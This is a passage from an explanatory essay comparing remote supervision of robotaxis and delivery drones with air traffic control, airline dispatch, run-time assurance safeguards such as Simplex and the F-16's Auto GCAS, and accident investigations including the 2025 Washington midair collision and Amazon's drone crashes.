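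Robotaxi companies also give priority to the machine on board, by letting the car reject a remote operator's advice. The case for this is weaker than the case for TCAS, though. TCAS has one job and does not depend on the software that flies the aircraft. When a car rejects advice, the decision often comes from the same driving software whose uncertainty triggered the request for help. Giving the onboard machine priority makes most sense when a separate, simpler system makes the decision.

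Überlingen also shows how a simple operator-to-vehicle ratio can understate workload. Three aircraft are very few for a controller, but he was in trouble because they needed different things on different frequencies while his equipment was failing. Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

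### Washington, 29 January 2025

At 8.48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River, and the jet was about to land on one of the shorter runways. The two paths crossed with very little height between them.

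Normal radar separation would have required the two aircraft to be a mile and a half apart, or 500 feet apart in height. The tower instead used visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it, with no minimum distance. A former manager told the NTSB that the tower used visual separation for helicopters "99% of the time". An army instructor admitted that he had sometimes asked for it before he could see the other aircraft, because he might otherwise have had to wait and he expected to spot it within seconds. He assumed that other experienced pilots did the same. A controller can't tell from the radio call whether the pilot has actually seen the other aircraft.

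Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains why the controller was slow to notice the problem. The controller expected visual separation to work because it had worked many times before. The conflict also developed gradually and in the dark, while he was busy with other tasks.

The controller was handling both the helicopters and the aeroplanes. Under the tower's procedures, these were normally separate positions until 9.30 p.m. on weekdays, but a supervisor could combine them. The tower had combined them at 3.40 that afternoon, and they had been separate for only about an hour and twenty minutes that day. The supervisor on duty that evening said there were enough people to split them, but he had not seen a need to. He rated the complexity of the traffic at 2 out of 5, while the assistant controller rated it at 4. The controller had felt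 "a little overwhelmed" ten to fifteen minutes before the collision. His load eased when one or two helicopters left, then rose again about 90 seconds before the collision.

The tower had spare capacity that went unused because nobody asked for it. The supervisor had been in that position for more than two hours, which Wilson thinks probably made him less alert. Controllers had a right to regular breaks under their union agreement, but supervisors did not. The tower had also stopped requiring supervisors to record when and why they combined the positions. The NTSB wants the FAA to limit supervisors' time on duty, give them a tool for assessing risk, and require those records again. A fleet centre could go further and automatically bring in another operator when the workload passes a set level, so that the decision doesn't depend on a tired person noticing that a colleague is struggling.

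The safeguards behind the controller did little to help. Conflict alerts were common at the tower, and Wilson raises the concern that controllers had become desensitised to them. An alert also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS, worked as designed, but it does not issue climb or descend commands close to the ground, so the crew never got one. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) estimates that a newer system that uses the positions other aircraft broadcast could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The two crews could not hear each other because the helicopters had a separate frequency, and overlapping transmissions blocked parts of what the controller said.

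The NTSB mainly blames decisions the FAA made years earlier. The FAA had placed the helicopter route close to a landing path, failed to review it regularly, and not acted on data showing repeated close encounters. The NTSB also lists as causes the tower team's workload and poor situational awareness, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum height. As with the shuttle's foam, many incidents without harm had made a dangerous arrangement look acceptable. A more attentive controller might have prevented this collision, but the route would have remained dangerous.

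### The Newark outages

Controllers in the Washington tower could see their traffic and talk to it, but three months later the controllers who guide aircraft into Newark, New Jersey, lost both radar and radio contact. They work in Philadelphia and depended on telecommunications lines from New York for their radar picture. On 28 April 2025 a line failed and the backup did not take over properly, causing an outage of up to about 90 seconds. A second outage of about the same length followed before dawn on 9 May.

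No aircraft collided. The crews had their last instructions, their own instruments and TCAS, and pilots train for the loss of radio contact. In the terms used for drones and driverless cars, every aircraft in the sector lost its link at once, but they stayed safe because each had a crew who could carry on alone. However, the failure lasted only ninety seconds, and a longer one with more aircraft close to landing would have been much harder to handle.

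The outages reduced capacity even after they ended. Several controllers took leave to recover from the first one, which left the centre short of staff. The FAA then capped Newark at 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during construction on one of its runways. The cap kept the workload manageable for the remaining controllers, but passengers faced weeks of delays and cancellations. A company whose control centre had similar problems would have to accept a similar loss of business.

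### A safety record that includes pilots

The Washington collision was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001. That is a very good record for a system that handles tens of thousands of flights a day. It shows that people on the ground can keep large numbers of fast machines apart for many years if the machines report their positions and follow plans the controllers know about, and if somebody limits the traffic.

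Controllers have hardly ever had to make up for poor judgement on board, so the record doesn't show that they could. If an engine fails or a storm lies ahead, the pilots deal with it and tell the controller what they need. A driverless car asks its control centre for help with this sort of problem. Nearly all the objects controllers work with also carry transponders, unlike the cyclists and traffic cones a car meets.

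Pilots also cause failures, and both collisions involved mistakes in the cockpit. An autonomous aircraft could follow a TCAS command at once, without a crew discussing whom to believe. Removing the pilots might therefore make this last layer more reliable while weakening almost everything before it. The record of air traffic control doesn't show which effect would be larger, because it includes almost no large aircraft without pilots.

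### Airline dispatchers and Waymo's objection

Airline dispatchers are a different precedent from air traffic controllers. They work for the airline, usually in its operations centre, and aren't responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A dispatcher plans the route and fuel, checks the weather, and follows the flight until it lands.

Under US rules for scheduled airlines, the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning a flight and for delaying or releasing it. It can't leave until both are satisfied that it can be made safely. The dispatcher must then monitor the flight, pass on any information that affects its safety, and cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it can't continue safely. The captain has the final say in the air. Dispatchers need a federal licence. Airlines may not normally schedule them for more than ten hours of duty at a stretch, whereas Aurora's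 remote staff work twelve-hour shifts.

Senator Markey compared remote operators with aircraft dispatchers when he wrote to the companies in February 2026. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former navy pilot, rejected the comparison in the company's reply. He argued that dispatchers actively monitor a flight, its weather and its mechanical condition for the whole journey, whereas Waymo's assistants deal with one request, typically within seconds, and then return to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

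This is a convincing description of the assistants' work. They don't follow a whole trip as a dispatcher follows a flight, and they would do badly if asked to take responsibility for a trip when they saw only ten seconds of it. Aurora compares its staff with dispatchers, but it means trucking dispatchers, who advise human drivers and don't share legal responsibility for the journey as an airline dispatcher does with a captain.

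But the objection doesn't settle who does the dispatcher's job for a driverless car. Someone still has to decide whether a car should set out during a flood warning, and call it back if conditions change. At an airline, the dispatcher and the captain are both named, licensed people with the power to stop the flight. The nearest equivalent to a dispatcher for driverless cars is probably the fleet manager who decides where they may go, but Markey's questions were mostly about the assistants.

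## Automatic safeguards that act without the control centre

An autonomous car has to respond on its own when a child runs out from between two parked cars. A dispatcher or fleet manager can cancel a trip before it starts, and a remote operator can advise a car that is unsure of the way, but none of them can do much in an emergency that sudden. The car's driving software is too complex for anyone to verify completely, so engineers have looked for ways to guarantee a safe response without trusting all of it.

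### Stopping distance and remote reactions

A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels before its brakes come on plus the distance it travels while slowing down. For speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, this is v·t + v²/(2a).

Take a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h, or 34 mph) that can brake at 6 m/s². Once the brakes are on, it needs about 19 metres to stop, whoever applied them. The rest depends on the reaction time:

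| | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard system | 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 18.75 m | about 20 m |
| Remote operator | 2.5 s | 37.5 m | 18.75 m | about 56 m |

The assumed 2.5 seconds has to cover the video delay, the time the operator needs to notice the danger and respond, and the delay in sending the command back to the car. If the child appears 30 metres ahead, the onboard system stops the car about 10 metres short of the child. The operator's command arrives after the car has passed the child's position at full speed. For the operator to stop the car in time, the whole sequence would have to take no more than 0.75 seconds, which would be quick even for a driver sitting in the car.

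Lower speeds shorten the distance needed. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, the same operator needs about 13 metres and the onboard system about 2. An operator can also reduce the risk beforehand, for instance by routing cars away from a school at closing time, but only the onboard system can react soon enough once the child is in the road.

### Run-time assurance step by step

A fast reaction is useful only if it is correct, and testing alone can hardly prove that it will be. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours.

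Run-time assurance gets round this by limiting what the complex software can do. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple safety controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The complex controller may be a neural network. The following cycle repeats many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
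2. The monitor predicts the machine's state at the next check if it takes that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the safety controller could still keep the machine within its limits from that state.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the proposed action. If not, the safety controller takes over immediately.

The machine only enters states that have passed this check, so the safety controller can always keep it safe. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the complex controller is, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof. It assumes that the machine starts in a safe state and that the other parts work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety controller and the switching logic must run correctly for the guarantee to hold.

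Airliners already use a version of this kind of safeguard. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a sophisticated controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

After an automatic safeguard takes control, some designs hand it back as soon as the danger has passed. Others wait until a person has looked at the problem. A control centre could do this job well, because the machine is by then in a safe state and there is less hurry.

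### Where to draw the boundary

The recoverable set is the set of states from which the safety controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. It excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time.

For a car heading towards a wall, the boundary is the stopping distance, v²/(2a), which is 18.75 metres for the car in the table. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks. At 25 metres from the wall, it will still have 23.5 metres at the next check, so it may carry on. At 20 metres, it would have only 18.5 metres at the next check, so the safety controller brakes now.

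Most machines have no such simple formula. Engineers can calculate a recoverable set in advance, but the methods become impractical for complicated machines and often leave out many states that are recoverable. Instead, the safeguard can simulate the escape manoeuvre at every check and see whether it ends somewhere safe, such as at rest for a car or in a holding circle for an aircraft. This handles changing surroundings better, but a long manoeuvre is harder to predict accurately.

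Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that with such checks, even the backup controller does not need to be verified in advance. If that controller fails to find a new escape route, the machine can follow the last one that passed the checks. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the aircraft still provably avoided collisions.

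All these methods rely on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. Suppose rain halves the car's braking to 3 m/s². It now needs 37.5 metres to stop, but a monitor still set for 6 m/s² won't brake until the wall is 20 metres away, and the car will hit it at about 10 metres per second. A monitor always set for a wet road avoids this crash, but on dry days it will brake hard for obstacles that the driving software would have handled comfortably. In traffic, needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

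### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance in fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path an F-16 would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. If the path would enter that margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, then hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

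Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had the skill and the independent view that McDermid asks of a supervisor, and he noticed the problem in time, but he could intervene only by radio and the student couldn't hear him.

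The developers' main worry was that pilots would switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a pull-up when no collision was imminent, would probably be enough to make pilots do so. The developers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second and preventing collisions their third.

To find out what counts as interference, the developers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a system that activates after that limit should intervene only when the pilot isn't going to. The remote operator in the table needs more time than that to react, so nobody in a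 control centre could approve the manoeuvre first.

The system does not act during landing or refuelling, or when it detects a fault in equipment it relies on. This last restriction guards against the kind of failure behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could turn it off. The operator of a driverless fleet would have to decide who, if anyone, should be able to turn off such a system.

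Air Force Magazine reported that the system saved two pilots within four months of being introduced. The latest official total, from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither total has an end date, and the system was still in service in March 2026, so the current number may be higher.

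Counting saves takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three saves on the F-22 fighter, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. Saves are easier to be sure of when the pilot was unconscious, as in two F-16 incidents over Nevada that the article also describes.

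The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. Confirming that estimate would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the number of saves. Still, the system has probably saved a dozen pilots' lives, which is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

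Keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground is also easier than keeping a robotaxi from hitting a child, because the ground doesn't move and surveyors have already mapped it. No map shows where a child will step into the road, so the car's monitor needs sensors and software to detect the child.

### The aviation standard

Drone makers who want to use run-time assurance can follow a standard from ASTM International, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which revises a first version from 2017. It covers aircraft with a "complex function", meaning any part that has not gone through the usual aviation safety process, such as a machine-learning autopilot or a component borrowed from the car industry.

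The standard's architecture is close to Simplex, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. It adds an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency before the monitor uses them. Designers set "predefined bounds" that the aircraft must never cross. From these they derive a trigger threshold at which the monitor acts. If the aircraft crosses a bound, the whole run-time assurance system has failed. The system covers only problems that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle.

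ASTM allows a person to serve as the complex function or as a recovery function, so a remote operator could in principle be the backup for an autonomous drone. But a recovery function must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. For a person, that evidence would have to show that someone is always available and notices the problem, and that the connection works and leaves enough time to respond. This may be feasible for a drone hovering at a safe height, but the stopping-distance calculation shows that it isn't for a car about to hit someone.

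The standard doesn't amount to official approval. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

### How far can engineers assure learned components?

In 2017 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, announced its Assured Autonomy programme, which funded research on how to assure machines with learned components, both during design and in use. Learned components are difficult to assure because engineers train them on examples instead of writing down the rules they follow, so there is no line-by-line specification to check them against.

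Optimists think the surrounding architecture can largely solve this problem. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component "may still contain surprises", but argues that monitors and a safe alternative keep these from affecting safety. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar case, but caution that run-time assurance should add to some existing confidence in the main controller rather than replace it. They also advise against using it where a simple controller would do, because every monitor adds cost and parts that can fail.

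The optimists' argument is strong when the learned component only proposes movements, because a monitor can check any proposed movement against the laws of motion, whatever produced it. The argument is much weaker when the learned component also detects the obstacles. If the software misses a pedestrian and the monitor uses the same list of objects, the monitor will treat the road as clear even though its calculations are correct.

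Adding more copies of the software doesn't fix this because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, learned components often share design faults and can make the same mistake at once. The paper favours backups that use different algorithms or kinds of sensor, and extends the Simplex idea from control to perception. For example, a simple check of laser measurements might detect something solid ahead without identifying it. This seems the most promising approach for cars, but it is still much harder than the F-16's task of comparing a flight path with a map.

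*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, reviews four years of NASA-funded research on electric air taxis and delivery drones. One team built an automated copilot that learned how early a pilot wanted warnings about an unreliable sensor. The team could still prove that the system met each of its safety requirements, but the learned part had a very narrow job. Even then, the team had no principled way to decide when to stop training it. They ran 50 trials and the values settled after about 35, but different starting values could have led to different warning thresholds. Neogi and colleagues call ending the training "more an art than a science". They leave open the question of how to discover unintended behaviour in a larger learned system.

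### People as the backup

The same NASA programme examined the effects of changing how work is divided between people and machines. Aircraft safety analyses often assume that the crew will deal with a fault. Neogi and colleagues doubt that designers can always rely on this, for much the same reasons McDermid gives about supervisors. If the software that controls an air taxi's rotors fails badly, it is unclear whether a pilot could do anything.

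Researchers at Penn State simulated a day of drone deliveries, with five vehicles and 60 flights, and gave one vehicle a deteriorating battery. They tried several ways of dividing the monitoring among people and machines. None detected the fault perfectly, and accuracy depended heavily on who had which information and when they checked. Agents also monitored less reliably when they were busy. If a delivery is late, somebody complains, but a missed check usually goes unnoticed as long as nothing is wrong. The simulation shows that assigning someone to monitor doesn't ensure that they will, though a computer model can't show how often real operators would miss the battery fault.

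Formal proofs have a similar gap. Another team, at Iowa State, found that if the designers leave a dangerous situation out of their model, a proof based on that model can't establish that the system is safe.

People often fill such gaps. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of them, and in over 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. The pilots were on board and had been following the flight, so they had a better chance of responding well than a remote operator who has just received an alert. The figures also leave out incidents in which pilots failed. Even so, they are a good reason not to remove people from the system just because an automatic monitor has been added.

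### Errors of meaning

A monitor can enforce only the limits its designers have set on things it can measure, such as distance, speed or height. Many driving mistakes break none of these limits. A car that misreads a red light as green may enter the junction at a legal speed with nothing in its path, and it will then pass every stopping-distance check. The same is true of a car that drives past a stopped school bus, as a Waymo car did in Austin, Texas.

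If designers added a rule that the car must not pass a school bus with its stop sign out, the monitor would need to recognise the bus and the sign, which is the task the driving software got wrong. A second detector of a different kind would help with the signs and signals that designers have thought of, but not with a police officer's improvised gesture or a handwritten notice at a road closure.

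People are usually much better than automatic systems at interpreting signs and signals, and a car that is unsure what a sign means can often stop and wait while it asks the control centre. No run-time monitor can fill this role. But a car that confidently misreads a signal will not ask, so an operator who only answers requests will not learn of the mistake unless someone finds it in the recordings afterwards or a witness reports it.

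## Drones, from one crew per aircraft to one person for many

Pilots in control centres flew the first large military drones themselves, rather than stepping in only when the aircraft needed help. The US Air Force used the Predator from 1996 to 2018 and still flies its larger successor, the Reaper, which its manufacturer, General Atomics, calls the Predator B. The crew, a pilot and a sensor operator who works the cameras, sit at two consoles in a ground control station.

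Crews control the aircraft over a direct radio link when it is near the station and through a satellite when it is farther away. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command takes at least a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, and the picture showing its effect takes another quarter of a second to come back. With processing, the total can exceed a second. This delay is tolerable in cruise but makes landing very difficult. The Air Force has therefore used one crew near the runway for take-off and landing and another, often on a different continent, for the mission, with a handover between them.

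The pilot also can't feel what the aircraft is doing. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) cites a Reaper accident in which the crew had trouble recognising a stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

### The Nogales crash

On the night of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was patrolling the Mexican border with a Predator B. A General Atomics pilot flew it from the first console in a station at Sierra Vista, Arizona, while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second. The consoles were nearly identical, so that the pilot could move to the second if the first failed. But one lever, called the condition lever, did a different job on each, as the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains:

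| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators normally left the lever in the middle. A pilot who switched consoles had to push it forward first, or the switch would stop the engine. The events of that night followed from this:

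1. The first console froze. The pilot phoned his instructor, who was in a building across the airfield apron, although CBP had approved him to fly this aircraft only with an instructor in the station.
2. He transferred control to the second console without using the checklist, which was within reach. The lever was in the middle, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.
3. The aircraft went over to battery power and shut down several systems to save electricity, including its satellite link and its transponder.
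4. The pilot saw that it was losing height but didn't know why. The second console was not showing engine data, which camera operators don't use, and the same warning tone served for every fault. He could not tell whether this console had frozen too.
5. He sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route, the path it flies by itself when it has no connection. Without an engine it sank out of radio range.
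6. It crashed at about 3.50 a.m., within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

The second console was working all along, and the pilot could probably have restarted the engine if he had understood what was wrong. A Coast Guard crew had restarted the engine of a very similar aircraft in July 2004, after the same kind of switch cut off its fuel.

The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause. It listed the repeated console failures, poor maintenance and CBP's weak oversight only as contributing factors. That ranking seems too hard on the pilot. With the camera lever in its normal position, only the checklist prevented a console switch from stopping the engine, and he had to remember it in a hurry, in the middle of the night. He had 519 hours on the older Predator, whose console has no condition lever, and 27 on this model.

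A checklist is a weak defence against a control whose function changes, because people skip checklists under the same pressure that makes mistakes likely. After the crash, engineers proposed blocking the transfer while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This is much better because it still works when the pilot forgets. The same precaution would suit any control centre where one person or console takes over from another. For example, a remote driver whose steering wheel is centred should not be able to take over a turning car until the wheel matches the car's steering.

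The frozen console was also a known problem. The station's logbook recorded nine such failures in three months, including two before take-off on the day of the crash. Staff usually just restarted the system. After the last failure before the flight, they swapped the main circuit boards of the two consoles, which may just have moved the fault to the backup. CBP and General Atomics had come to accept the failures as routine, much as shuttle managers had accepted foam strikes.

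The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. The NTSB asked CBP to find out why the consoles froze, give urgent faults their own warnings, record conversations in the station, and have a backup pilot readily available. It asked the FAA to require that drones keep their transponders powered throughout flight and that operators report every safety-related malfunction within 30 days. The NTSB doubted that one pilot per drone was enough in an emergency.

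### Lost-link routes

The Predator B's lost-link route was a loop of positions and heights, which the aircraft flew until the crew regained contact. The aircraft couldn't land by itself, so if the link never came back, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the loop. The loop gave the crew time to fix the connection, but it was hardly a minimal risk condition, because it didn't end in a stable state.

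The NTSB found that the contractor who drew these routes had no standard method for making them safe and gave too little thought to the people and property underneath. Pilots did not know where the aircraft would go first. One pilot had entered a lost-link height at take-off and did not raise it when the aircraft flew on to an area that needed a higher one. CBP had also changed routes without telling air traffic control.

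Before it crashed, the drone sank below its reserved block of airspace, which ran from 14,000 to 16,000 feet, and glided down through airspace open to other aircraft. Air traffic controllers could no longer see it because its transponder was off. The pilot did not tell them it had left the block, and nobody declared an emergency.

The NTSB wanted future lost-link routes to end in a safe place to crash. It also wanted a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link, either automatically or by satellite. People plan a lost-link route in advance for when they can't reach the aircraft, so somebody has to revise it whenever the flight changes and share it with everyone nearby.

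### Studies of military drone accidents

Jaussi and Hoffmann summarise four studies of Predator and Reaper accidents. Williams did the first for the FAA in 2004. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable published the second in 2006, and Tvaryanas and Thompson published the third, *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, in 2008. Giese, Carr and Chahl published the fourth in 2013. "Class A" is the Air Force's most serious accident category, which includes any loss of an aircraft.

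| Study | Sample | Period | Share attributed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 15 Class A Predator accidents | December 1999 to December 2003 | 67% had human factors among the causes |
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | 42 Air Force accidents, 38 of them Predators | 1993 to 2003 | 79.1% involved human factors |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 54 Predator accidents and 41 near misses | Fiscal years 1997 to 2005 | 50.5% included failures by the crew |
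| Giese, Carr and Chahl | 52 Class A Predator and Reaper accidents | 2004 to 2012 | 42% involved human error |

The second and third studies cover many of the same years and share two researchers, yet their results differ by almost 30 percentage points, so the figures are not good evidence of a steady improvement. The results most likely differ because the studies counted different things, since "human factors" can include mistakes by supervisors and organisations as well as by the crew. The third study also included near misses.

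Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the opposite trend. Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist assisting the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that equipment had been the main problem in Predator accidents from 1997 to 2006, but that human error caused 83 per cent of more recent ones. He said the accident rate was also rising, mostly because of people, so better equipment alone would not explain the larger share of accidents caused by human error.

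Moving the pilot to the ground did not get rid of pilot error. In American general aviation, which excludes scheduled airlines and the military, pilots were the main cause of 75 per cent of non-commercial accidents and 63 per cent of commercial ones in 2014. The kinds of error were also similar in drones and crewed aircraft. Three of the four drone studies ranked the kinds of error, and all three found mistakes of skill the most common, then bad decisions, then misperceptions, the same order researchers had already found in crewed aircraft.

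Predators crashed far more often than crewed aircraft. In the five years to fiscal 2005 the Air Force lost 14.2 of them per 100,000 flight hours, against 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann consider the comparison incomplete and would rather compare aircraft at the same stage of service, because accident rates generally fall as a type builds up hours. At the start of the five years the Predator fleet had flown about 17,500 hours in total and the A-10 fleet nearly 3.8 million. Their objection is reasonable, but some of the Predator's problems had more to do with haste than with the aircraft being new. The Air Force had bought it as a technology demonstration and rushed it into service, which affected the design of the control station and the first training programmes.

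Later figures are hard to interpret. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* counts 271 drone accidents in fiscal years 2011 to 2017, with 43 in the first year, 38 in the last and no clear trend. The accident rate could still have risen or fallen, depending on how much the drones flew each year. None of these figures isolates the effect of automation, because the aircraft, software and crews' experience all changed at the same time.

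### One supervisor for many delivery drones

Contrary to the NTSB's 2007 advice, delivery companies have made one person responsible for several drones at once. They can do this because nobody flies the drones by hand. According to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026), seven drone operators, including Amazon, Zipline and Alphabet's Wing, now hold certificates under Part 135, the rules for charter and small cargo airlines.

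Amazon's MK30 has six motors and carries up to five pounds (2.3 kg). It flies to the customer's address, releases the parcel over the yard and returns. Arab 48's *السلطات الأميركية تحقق في سقوط مسيّرة توصيل تابعة لـ"أمازون" فوق منزل* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that cameras and sensors let the drone avoid obstacles that satellite pictures may not show, such as washing lines. Wing's drones and Zipline's newer model hover and lower the parcel on a line. The supervisor typically watches a map showing each drone's position and condition. They can stop launches, call a drone back or make it land, but they have no stick for steering it around an obstacle such as a cable.

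The FAA has approved the operator-to-vehicle ratio company by company, so no single figure applies to the industry. Companies want more drones per pilot because they would then need fewer pilots. Amazon told reporters that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. If each flight takes ten minutes and the service runs ten hours a day, about 100 drones are in the air at any moment. Amazon would need 100 pilots on duty if each handled one drone, but only ten if each handled ten.

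Researchers can estimate how many drones one person can supervise from how long each drone can be left alone and how long the person needs to deal with it when it needs help. But, as with robotaxis, many drones may need help at once, for instance in a thunderstorm. The best a supervisor can do then is give them all one order, such as to return or land, and rely on each drone to carry it out safely.

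Wrong settings contributed to an accident at a drone light show over Lake Eola in Orlando in December 2024. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the NTSB's final report. One pilot was in charge of the show. The flight area was 59 feet too far towards the spectators, and the pilot had not updated the geofence, the virtual boundary that drones should not cross. He lost control of 43 drones but let the show go on. One of them hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery, at about 45 mph.

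The pilot had flown about 300 shows. He told investigators that stepping in might have created more hazards, which is plausible with so many drones in the air. He also said that another five or ten minutes with his checklist might have prevented the accident. When one person controls many machines, the most valuable checks come before take-off. The company, Sky Elements, now requires two certified pilots at every show. It also has someone else verify the settings and then locks them.

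### The Arizona crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The investigators' account of the first collision is on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records. The second drone's take-off time comes from Adam Report (2025), a blog that copied the corresponding NTSB text.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area for obstacles and finds none |
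| 7.30 to 8.00 | A construction crew raises a mobile crane 1.25 miles from Amazon's base |
| 9.47 | The first drone leaves, with a planned height of about 200 feet |
| 9.49 | It hits the crane's boom |
| 9.56 | The second drone leaves on a similar track |
| 9.58 | It hits the boom while the crane operator is still examining the first impact |

A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Amazon's ground crews scanned for obstacles in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up at half past seven could stand in the drones' path for hours before the next scan. The onboard sensors should have detected obstacles between scans, but neither drone avoided the crane's boom, despite daylight, calm air and ten miles of visibility.

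The second collision is more worrying for anybody who relies on control centres, because the first drone's data stopped in mid-flight and another drone took off on nearly the same route more than seven minutes later. The staff may not have known about the crane, but an unexplained loss of contact is reason enough to hold further launches on a route until someone has looked into it. Mission control would have written that rule down before the first flight, and software could apply it automatically.

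Amazon suspended its Arizona deliveries for a day. FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* quotes a spokesman as confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". The company still added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a "systemic problem", according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* (2025). AOPA has the better argument, because even if every component worked as Amazon intended, the system sent a second drone into a crane that the first had already hit. As of August 2026, the NTSB had published a factual report but had not stated a probable cause.

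Amazon's drones have had other accidents:

- In September 2024 two collided during a test of engine failure. That December two more crashed in Oregon because of wrong altitude readings, and Amazon paused deliveries the next month.
- In November 2025 one clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, after a delivery. FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025) reports that it then made an automatic emergency landing, which Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing".
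- In February 2026 one hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas.
- On 20 November 2026 one rose into a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and came down between a garage roof and some power lines.

A supervisor could hardly have reacted in time to prevent the two cable strikes, but the automatic landing in Waco probably limited the damage.

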